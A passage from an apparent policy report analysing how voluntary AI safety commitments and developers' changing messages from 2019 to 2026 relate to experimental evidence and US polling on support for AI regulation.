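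In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments are a normal step towards law. Legislators seldom know in advance whether a rule about a new technology will work, and a company that has already followed the rule voluntarily gives them some evidence. Companies can also want the law for selfish reasons. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) cite a theory that some firms adopt costly standards in the hope of triggering tough regulation that will burden their rivals. David Sacks has similarly accused Amodei of regulatory capture.

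### Experiments on environmental promises

The main evidence that voluntary programmes can forestall regulation comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The researchers ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all groups that press for environmental rules. They told participants about voluntary programmes in which companies restrained their own behaviour, and measured how much participants still wanted the government to step in. The proposed laws were much stricter than the programmes, and one would have banned all plastic packaging for food and drink.

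Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less interested in strict regulation. The effect on officials is particularly important because they can drop a proposal even if the public still wants it.

The effect depended on how many companies took part. In an earlier version of the work, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported that people responded only when nearly all companies in an industry joined. The published article reports only that the effects were strongest when all of them did, so a partial programme might also have some effect.

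In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that when companies announce that they are adopting a politically contested practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs, public support for laws requiring that practice can increase. The effect depended on people's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe the increase as moderate and particularly evident among conservatives. Perhaps some conservatives who dismiss environmental campaigners take a problem more seriously when a large business acts on it.

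Kim, Macey and Underhill then ran two experiments of their own with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the US population. They used real company promises and real proposals for laws.

The first experiment was about plastic waste. Some participants read about Coca-Cola's promises to reduce it, and others did not. Separately, the researchers told some participants that Coca-Cola supported a bill to put deposits on bottles, others that it opposed the bill, and the rest nothing about its position. The promises had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible but did not make it noticeably better at persuading people to support or oppose the bill.

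Good conduct may improve people's opinion of an AI developer without persuading them to take its advice about the law, which is discouraging for a developer that hopes its conduct will make people listen to its views on policy.

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts and an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, or 5 points when the researchers compared each person's own answers.

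They also repeated the test of an industry-wide promise, which had no significant effect on support for regulation in the full sample. Among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, and this result was only marginally significant.

| Experiment | Who made the promise | Law people judged | Effect on support for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
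| Malhotra and colleagues | Part or all of an industry | Much stricter than the promise | Fell, most strongly when all companies joined |
| Dana and Nadler | Individual companies | Would make the same practice compulsory | Could rise, depending on people's politics |
| Kim and colleagues, plastic | Coca-Cola | Deposits on bottles | No significant change |
| Kim and colleagues, insecticides | Walmart | A garden ban, a full ban or labels | Rose by about 3 points out of 100 |
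| Kim and colleagues, repeat of the 2018 test | A whole industry | Strict rules, as in the original | No significant change in the full sample |

### Why the results differ

The number of companies that make a commitment explains part of the difference. A law against selling an insecticide would have less effect if every supermarket had already stopped selling it than if only one had stopped and its competitors were free to continue.

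The proposed laws also differed in how far they went beyond what companies had promised. Someone who learns that McDonald's can manage without eggs from caged hens may conclude that a law against cages is practical. Someone who learns that food companies are using a bit less plastic might decide that a ban on all plastic packaging would be excessive. So a promise could build support for a law that requires the promised conduct and weaken support for one that goes much further. If this holds for AI, a developer's voluntary testing might make compulsory testing more popular and a ban on frontier AI development less popular.

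Kim and colleagues found signs that a company's promise can both raise and lower support for regulation. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and this belief was associated with more support for it. But they also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support. These associations don't prove that either belief changed support, but they could explain why the overall effect was small.

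A small addition to the model from the second section shows how this could work. Let H again be the danger a person perceives. Let P be the share of that danger she expects a company's promise to prevent, and L the share she expects a law to prevent. She then expects the law to prevent H(L − P) more harm than the promise would. The numbers below are again illustrative.

| Situation | H | P | L | Harm expected without a law, H(1 − P) | Extra harm a law would prevent, H(L − P) |
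|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promise | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8 | 4 |
| The promise only reassures her | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 | 2 |
| The promise also alarms her and makes a law seem practical | 14 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 4.2 |

If a company's voluntary safety commitment only reassures a member of the public, she becomes more willing to let the company continue and sees less need for a law, as critics of such commitments fear. If it also alarms her, she wants a law slightly more than before and is slightly less willing to let development continue without one.

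### Whether AI companies could do the same

Companies should find it easier to act together when their industry has few of them. The White House collected voluntary safety commitments from 16 AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights and report publicly on safety.

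The signatories included most of the American frontier industry, but not Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. Missing one company may matter more for AI than for insecticides. Most of an insecticide's harm stops when nine of ten equally large sellers stop selling it, but one careless AI developer could release a system that causes a catastrophe even if the other nine are careful. People who understand this should find a partial promise less reassuring, although many might hear that "the AI companies" have made a deal with the White House and never ask which ones are missing.

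AI companies also disagree in public about whether promises are enough. Amodei of Anthropic and Lehane of OpenAI both asked for binding rules in 2026, which makes it hard to conclude that either company thinks a law is unnecessary. People in the insecticide experiment had to guess that Walmart would not oppose regulation, whereas these companies have stated their position themselves. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 was much more like a promise that could forestall a law.

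The companies said they intended to follow the 2023 commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so they did not present them as a replacement for legislation. Anyone who read the document could see that the White House expected a law, but most people would have learned of the commitments from a headline, if at all.

Familiarity with an issue may also limit the effect. Kim and colleagues found a 3-point shift in opinion about an obscure insecticide but none about plastic waste. By 2026 most Americans had heard a good deal about AI and already wanted the government to regulate it, so another voluntary commitment is unlikely to change many minds.

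### What the companies did about their 2023 promises

A promise reassures people only if they believe the company will keep it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models or pays people who report flaws. A company got one point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

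Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Meta and Amazon both scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Some of those ten do little model development, so several of the commitments were a poor fit for them.

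The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (A later passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the average could not have exceeded 20.8%, because only five companies scored above zero and none earned full marks.) Scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

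The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no such models and so had nothing to mark. The companies that did make them averaged 84%.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because companies had promised to publish only some of this information and publishing security details may help thieves. A high score is also limited evidence. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A company may also have been doing what it promised before it signed.

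The White House had not created a system for monitoring the commitments or telling the public about progress. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. They also recommend more precise wording, because it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise to advance privacy.

Promises that nobody can check probably won't reassure people who follow the issue closely. With everyone else, the lack of checking may help the company, because they hear the promise when a president announces it and may never hear whether the company kept it. When a company openly weakens a promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause development, people at least have a chance to notice that only a law would have bound the company.

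### Lawmakers and the audience for a promise

Voluntary commitments could weaken politicians' support for regulation even if they don't weaken voters' support. Kim and colleagues say their studies reveal little about whether voluntary efforts give companies more influence when they lobby regulators directly. Malhotra and colleagues' result for officials suggests that such efforts might.

A promise to act may impress officials more than an opinion does. In *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism*, Poliquin and Hou (2023) tested chief executives' statements about police reform on 514 elected local politicians and found that executives' support for specific reforms had no effect. But police reform is outside most companies' business, so politicians have little reason to think executives know much about it. AI executives do know about AI, so politicians might listen to them, or might discount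 them because they have money at stake.

The public seems inclined to discount voluntary commitments. In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about regulations that AI companies propose, for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Of the respondents, 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% thought the motives were equally mixed, and a third were unsure. People this suspicious of companies that propose regulation would presumably be at least as suspicious of companies that offer voluntary commitments instead. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge a model's safety.

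A promise that involves the government may be more persuasive than one a company makes alone. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults who should manage the most powerful AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, a private company, a partnership between government and business, a multinational partnership, or nobody. People preferred the two kinds of partnership. A voluntary agreement signed at the White House could look like such a partnership even if the government can't enforce it. If voluntary commitments do reduce demand for an AI law, the government's apparent involvement may be part of the reason.

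### Trust in companies and support for restrictions

The closest evidence about AI itself comes from the 2023 survey in which people who trusted AI companies less were more supportive of restrictions. Bullock and colleagues analysed answers from 1,099 US adults and measured trust in companies with three questions: how much people trusted the companies, whether they believed the makers of AI systems put safety before profit, and whether they believed the makers could control all current and future versions.

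Among people of similar age, politics and other background who also had similar trust in government and in AI technology, those who trusted companies more were less supportive of restricting AI. Trust one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between a typical person and someone in the top sixth, was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI development and 0.11 less for banning advanced systems.

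When the researchers also accounted for perceived risk, the figure for slowing development fell to 0.14 and the link with bans disappeared. Perceived risk was a much stronger predictor of both. People who trust the companies may see less danger and therefore less need for restrictions. Or people who see little danger may have no reason to distrust the companies.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that people with more trust may expect companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily. That would fit the forestalling hypothesis, but the survey is correlational and didn't ask about any promise. The interviews also ended in July 2023, the month the first companies signed the White House commitments, so few respondents could have been reacting to them.

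In the same analysis, trust in government predicted more support for restrictions, but only after the researchers adjusted for trust in companies and in AI. Before the adjustment, their main measure of trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing or banning AI.

The link between trust in companies and opposition to restrictions is compatible with the seven-country survey. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link, but they asked about regulation in general rather than about slowing or banning development. Trust in companies might weaken demand for severe measures but not for ordinary rules. That would resemble the findings of Malhotra and colleagues, who studied voluntary programmes that competed with very strict laws. People also do not reject company-written rules outright. Lundgren and Tallberg found that proposals for such rules received average ratings above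 the midpoint of a 7-point scale, although American voters preferred government standards when they had to choose.

An experiment on AI could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an unrelated text, one company's promise to supervise itself, the same promise from every leading developer, or a promise combined with a request for a law. They would then ask separately about compulsory testing, a ban, and willingness to let more capable AI be built. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Walmart's, they would need about 770 people per group. Detecting an effect of 2 points out of 100 would require more than 1,700 per group.

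## What national polls show as the message changed

In September 2026, leaders of major AI companies called for AI development to slow down. In several national polls taken within about two weeks, most Americans surveyed also wanted slower development. But polls from 2025 had found much the same preference, so the 2026 results don't show that the companies persuaded anyone.

Questions that pollsters have repeated over several years are better evidence of change. Americans as a whole were about as concerned about AI in mid-2026 as in 2023, but young adults and Democrats had become more worried and Republicans less.

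### Polls taken after the calls to slow down

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from the same week. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults a week later, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives more detail on the AP-NORC poll described in the first section. The table paraphrases each poll's questions.

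| Poll (September 2026) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 | What should happen to AI development? | Most would slow it but not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13%, unsure or no answer 32% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 | Is it more important that the US develops AI safely and responsibly, or that it stays ahead of the world? | Safely 73%, ahead 23% |
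| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 | Which of four options for US companies is closest to your view? | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, something else or no answer 23% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| AP-NORC, late September | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |

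Stopping was less popular than slowing down when people could choose either, but it looks more popular in polls that ask about it separately. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third supported both. Many of them would presumably have chosen "slow down" from Quinnipiac's list. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban was similarly far lower when people could choose guardrails instead.

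Quinnipiac University found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Since 86% supported independent standards, at least 60% must have supported the standards and distrusted the leaders. So most Americans favour something close to what Amodei and Lehane have asked for but don't trust people in their position.

The poll also found that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least 55% both thought this and supported standards that might slow development. According to the report in Claims Journal, it is unclear which of the two people would put first. The Reuters/Ipsos question made respondents choose, and more chose safety, by a margin of 50 points. However, it contrasted developing AI "safely and responsibly" with staying ahead, and few people would say they want AI developed irresponsibly.

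Most voters already favoured caution before the companies took that position. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. In a March 2025 survey, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), 62% wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, and 20% wanted fewer rules even if this increased the risk. These questions differ too much from the September ones to measure a change in opinion.

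Comparing the 69% who had followed the news with everyone else would not help much. People who were already worried about AI are more likely to read about it, so a difference between the groups could have existed before the companies said anything.

### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Differences between pollsters can look like changes in opinion. In a poll published on 21 October 2026, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). A month earlier, only 39% had told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society. Opinion almost certainly did not worsen by 18 points in a month. Nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose a side, whereas half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or did not answer. Of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents who chose a side,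 78% were negative, so comparing only those people with the ABC respondents would make opinion appear to have improved.

A similar problem can make opinion look stable. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as the 64% in the AP-NORC poll seven months later. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Excluding the unsure respondents would raise Pew's figure to 75%, though there is no way to know how they would have answered without that option.

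The safest comparison is between answers to the same question from the same pollster. The longest such series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which covers whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup has asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) compared results from April 2025 and March 2026. A dash in the table means the pollster did not ask the question that year or its report gives no figure.

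| Series and answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pew Research Center** | | | | |
| More concerned than excited | 52% (Aug) | 51% (Aug) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | – | 64% (Aug) | – | 71% (June) |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | – | 62% | – | 67% (Feb) |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | – | 59% | – | 59% (Feb) |
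| **Gallup and Bentley University** | | | | |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years | – | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | – | – | 31% | 27% |
| **Quinnipiac University** | | | | |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | – | – | 69% (Apr) | 74% (Mar) |
| Would oppose a new data centre in their community | – | – | – | 65% (Mar), 72% (Sept) |
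| **Reuters/Ipsos** | | | | |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | – | – | – | 36% (Aug), 39% (Sept) |

All of these figures, like those in the ABC poll, predate the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, so they can't show whether the outcome changed anyone's mind.

Whether support for AI has fallen depends partly on the starting year. In Gallup's series, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose by 8 points between 2025 and 2026, returning to about its 2023 level. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell over the same year but remained higher than in 2023 or 2024. Pew's measure of concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since August 2023.

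Pew's overall figure held steady because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% in 2023 to 56% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% to 49%. Distrust of AI companies followed the same pattern between 2024 and 2026. It stayed at 59% overall, but rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

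Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while it stayed the same or fell among older people. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

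These changes are hard to explain with any simple account of how developers affect opinion. If developers' warnings had frightened the public, or their promises had reassured it, one might expect the total to have changed. A message could have frightened Democrats and reassured Republicans, but that would leave unexplained why the two groups responded so differently.

### Why a three-point rise proves little

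The Straits Times described September's 39% as the highest share to call AI's impact negative since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. It was 3 points higher than in August. For two separate random samples, the 95% margin of error on a change is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving the answer and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. The August figure probably comes from the survey that Ipsos (2026) ran for Reuters on 21–24 August, which had 1,215. With shares of 36% and 39%, the margin is 3.8 points.

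The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap of at least 3 points in either direction about 12% of the time. A small rise is more likely than a fall, but the evidence is too weak to support a headline about growing hostility.

Weighting makes the true margin wider. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 people in early 2026, so the survey was only as precise as a simple random sample of about 790. The same design effect would widen the margin on the Reuters/Ipsos change to 4.9 points. Ipsos's published margins of error suggest that its polls lose less precision than this, and that the margin on the change is about 4 points.

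A result being the highest since March is weak evidence of a rise. If opinion had stayed constant across six polls, the latest would still be the highest about one time in six. A pollster would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36% to 39%.

Some other changes are too large to dismiss as sampling error. Opposition to local data centres rose 7 points between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. The September poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, and if the March poll had a similar one, the margin of error on the change is at most about 5 points.

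### Opinion in other countries

Pew Research Center asked its question about concern and excitement in 24 other countries in both 2025 and 2026. The share of Swedes under 35 who were more concerned than excited rose from 24% to 45% in a year, and among those aged 50 and over it rose from 36% to 43%. Concern also rose among young people in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Pew finished these interviews in May 2026, before the calls to slow down and July's Hugging Face attack, so neither can explain the increase.

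British support for regulation may have been growing for longer. *What the UK public thinks about AI* cites surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute in which support for regulating AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25. The paper treats its own December 2025 finding, that 85% want stronger laws, as a continuation of that trend, and argues that the trend is real because differently worded surveys gave similar results. But its question asked people to choose between stronger laws and voluntary industry guidelines, which only 10% preferred. The rise from 62% to 72% may well be real, but the further rise to 85% could be due entirely to the different question.

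The December survey resembles the American polls in other ways. It found that 65% of British adults thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. About 80% distrusted their government's ability to control AI, and that group must include many of the people who wanted the government to pass stronger laws.

### Rival explanations for the change

Fear for jobs fits more of the evidence than the other explanations. Expectations of job losses rose in both Pew's and Gallup's series, and in Pew's they rose most among Americans aged 18 to 34, whose general concern about AI also rose most. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that in 34 of 37 countries, more people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs than to more jobs. The explanation also fits Sweden, where the report found that young adults were more likely to expect job losses than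 people aged 50 and over.

Fear of losing jobs to AI was also widespread before the summer of 2026. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a poll from early June in which 53% worried that they or someone they live with could lose a job to AI. The poll followed a wave of job cuts that companies had linked to AI. But some of the fear may come from executives who predict job losses, and people who dislike AI for other reasons may be quicker to believe that it will destroy jobs.

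Data centres are a weaker explanation for general unease about AI. Local opposition to them rose by 7 points in Quinnipiac's polls and, between early 2026 and the summer, by 12 points in Annenberg's, but views of AI in general hardly changed in either. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. If anger about data centres were spreading to AI as a whole, that share would probably have risen too.

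The same comparison limits how much security incidents can explain. Both the Hugging Face attack and the calls to slow down took place between Quinnipiac's two polls, yet people's expectations for their daily lives barely changed. Perhaps an attack on a company that most people had never heard of seemed irrelevant to daily life. The attack may have affected answers to other questions more. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many jobs disappearing and 33% for human extinction. But without an earlier result for the same question, this doesn't show that the attack made anyone more afraid of hacking.

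Election campaigning could help explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made AI development central to his economic agenda. Between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys, concern fell from 55% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 among conservative Republicans, but did not change significantly among moderates in either party. Strong partisans may simply be reacting to the president, whether they support or oppose him.

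By September 2026, Democrats and Republicans differed widely on some questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Developers' warnings might have contributed to this gap, since liberals in the July focus groups found the executives more convincing than conservatives did. But conservatives' concern fell, whereas merely disbelieving the warnings should have left it unchanged.

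AI was not a leading issue for most voters, so they are less likely to have thought hard about what any one executive said. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reported a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate. AI ranked last of 13 issues, even though half of the voters thought it was moving too fast. When Ipsos asked adults in August for the country's most important problem, AI was not a listed answer, and at most 7% can have named it under "other".

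General distrust probably does more to explain why opinion was already poor than why it changed recently. Amodei describes the distrust as decades old, and Pew found the same overall distrust of AI companies in 2026 as in 2024. But confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell by 5 points, which could make a promise of government supervision less reassuring. Gallup also found that the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. However, young people could have lost this trust because they feared for their jobs, in which case distrust would be a result of the other changes and not their cause.

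### How a study could separate these causes

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would measure change more precisely than drawing a new sample each time. Most people give similar answers from one month to the next, so much of the chance variation between samples would disappear. If answers in August and September had a correlation of 0.7, interviewing the same 1,277 people twice would reduce the margin of error on the Reuters/Ipsos change from 3.8 points to about 2.1, and a 3-point rise would be hard to dismiss as chance.

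Researchers would also need to know about each respondent's circumstances, such as whether they worked in a job that AI might replace, lived near a planned data centre, or had seen campaign advertisements about AI. If data centres were causing the concern, it should rise most where companies had announced new ones, and if the threat to jobs were the cause, it should rise most among people in exposed occupations, wherever they lived.

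The effect of developers' messages is harder to isolate because the messages reach the whole country at once. Daily polling would let researchers compare answers from just before and just after an unexpected announcement. But even that comparison would have been ambiguous in September 2026, because an Anthropic researcher had resigned earlier that month with a warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and the executives' appeals were partly a response to the summer's incidents.

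A survey experiment would solve this problem, but by late September 69% had already followed the news. If the appeal changed the views of 5 in every 100 people who had not heard it and had no further effect on the others, respondents who read it would differ from those who did not by only about 1.6 points on average. Even a large survey could miss an effect that small. A company could avoid this difficulty by letting independent researchers test its statement before the company publishes it.

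## How developers changed their message, 2019 to 2026

Overall concern about AI barely moved between 2023 and 2026, but developers changed what they said about oversight several times. Company documents and news reports show who said what and when, but not why a company changed its message or whether the change affected public opinion. New statements often coincided with a more capable model, an accident, a planned share sale or a pending law, sometimes with several of these at once.

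The table sorts the main statements by the four messages from the first section. Some placements are debatable because most statements combine more than one message.

| Date | Statement | Main messages |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI holds back the full GPT-2 | Danger, self-supervision |
| May 2023 | Altman's Senate testimony | Danger, outside supervision |
| May 2023 | Joint statement on extinction | Danger |
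| September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy | Danger, self-supervision |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's reply to departing safety staff | Self-supervision, benefit |
| May 2025 | OpenAI on "democratic AI" | Competition, self-supervision |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's revised policy | Self-supervision, with a weaker promise |
| April 2026 | Lehane on alarming talk | Benefit |
| June 2026 | Anthropic on an option to pause, and Amodei's policy essay | Danger, outside supervision |
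| September 2026 | Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Danger, outside supervision |
| November 2026 | Amodei's second essay on pacing | Danger, outside supervision |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman on superintelligence | Danger, supervision by the industry, benefit |

### From GPT-2 to Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. The company withheld the full version, saying people might use it to produce fake news or spam, then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. OpenAI alone decided that the model was too dangerous to release and, later, that it no longer was. The model's abilities were new, which supports this explanation, but some researchers suspected a publicity stunt.

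By 2023 OpenAI was asking for outside oversight. In May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go "quite wrong" and proposed independent audits and a federal agency to license the most capable models. That month he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also published proposals on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted the public to set its limits democratically but warned, according to The Decoder, against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", which meant the strictest rules would have applied to systems that nobody had yet built.

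Later in May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but proposed no particular policy. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and politicians in Washington and Brussels were considering rules. Either the release or the prospect of regulation could explain why executives spoke up that spring.

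In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic made a more specific promise. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and required stronger precautions at each higher level. If the precautions fell behind the models' capabilities, Anthropic would pause training. No law required the company to keep this promise, but outsiders could at least compare its conduct with the conditions it had set.

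OpenAI gave a vaguer assurance in May 2024, after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling future AI, resigned. Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman and Brockman responded to the resignations by saying that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence and that they took their role very seriously, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

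A year later, OpenAI wrote that its commitment to safety was growing stronger and that it wanted "democratic AI" to win over "authoritarian AI". It was announcing that its nonprofit parent would keep control of the business, a decision that followed discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In that position, OpenAI had reason to present itself as serving the public.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

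In his January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of danger but told readers to avoid "doomerism", partly meaning thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He said that sensational voices had called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. Quartz wrote that the essay also read as a positioning statement. The essay placed Anthropic between people who dismiss the danger and people who want to stop AI development, a convenient position for a company that sells AI and promises caution.

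The next month Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever its precautions fell behind. It replaced the promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals the company publishes and grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The new policy still provided for delay, but only while Anthropic had a significant lead over its competitors.

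Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He described the revision as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if the others carried on. His argument is serious, but a company seeking investors would also want to drop a promise that could force it to stop. The two motives are hard to separate because falling behind competitors would reduce both Anthropic's influence over safety and its revenue.

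In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. Amodei used it in his June policy essay as the main evidence that AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). He said that Anthropic and others had previously asked only for modest measures, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, because policymakers looked only at what AI could already do.

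Amodei says a new capability led him to ask for binding tests, and this explanation is plausible. But withholding a model also advertises how powerful it is, and the organisations that receive it first may become valuable customers.

### Softer talk, especially about jobs

Technology companies were meanwhile paying more attention to their reputations. In January 2026 Microsoft's AI division recruited a chief marketing officer and Nvidia appointed its first, according to Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight*. Digiday also noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had changed his tone about Anthropic. He accused the company of fearmongering in 2025, but in January, after Nvidia had invested roughly $10 billion in it, he called its product Claude "incredible".

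In April, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*). He criticised both "doomers" and optimists who promise everyone a life of leisure by the beach. He wanted companies to explain how AI would benefit people and their families.

The previous week, a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and authorities had found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would make humanity extinct. That would be reason enough to ask people to choose their words carefully, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason. An NBC News poll had recently found that 46% of US voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively.

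By September, Lehane was asking Congress for mandatory regulation. July's Hugging Face attack may explain part of this change, but not all of it, because OpenAI had already said in June that governments must set the rules.

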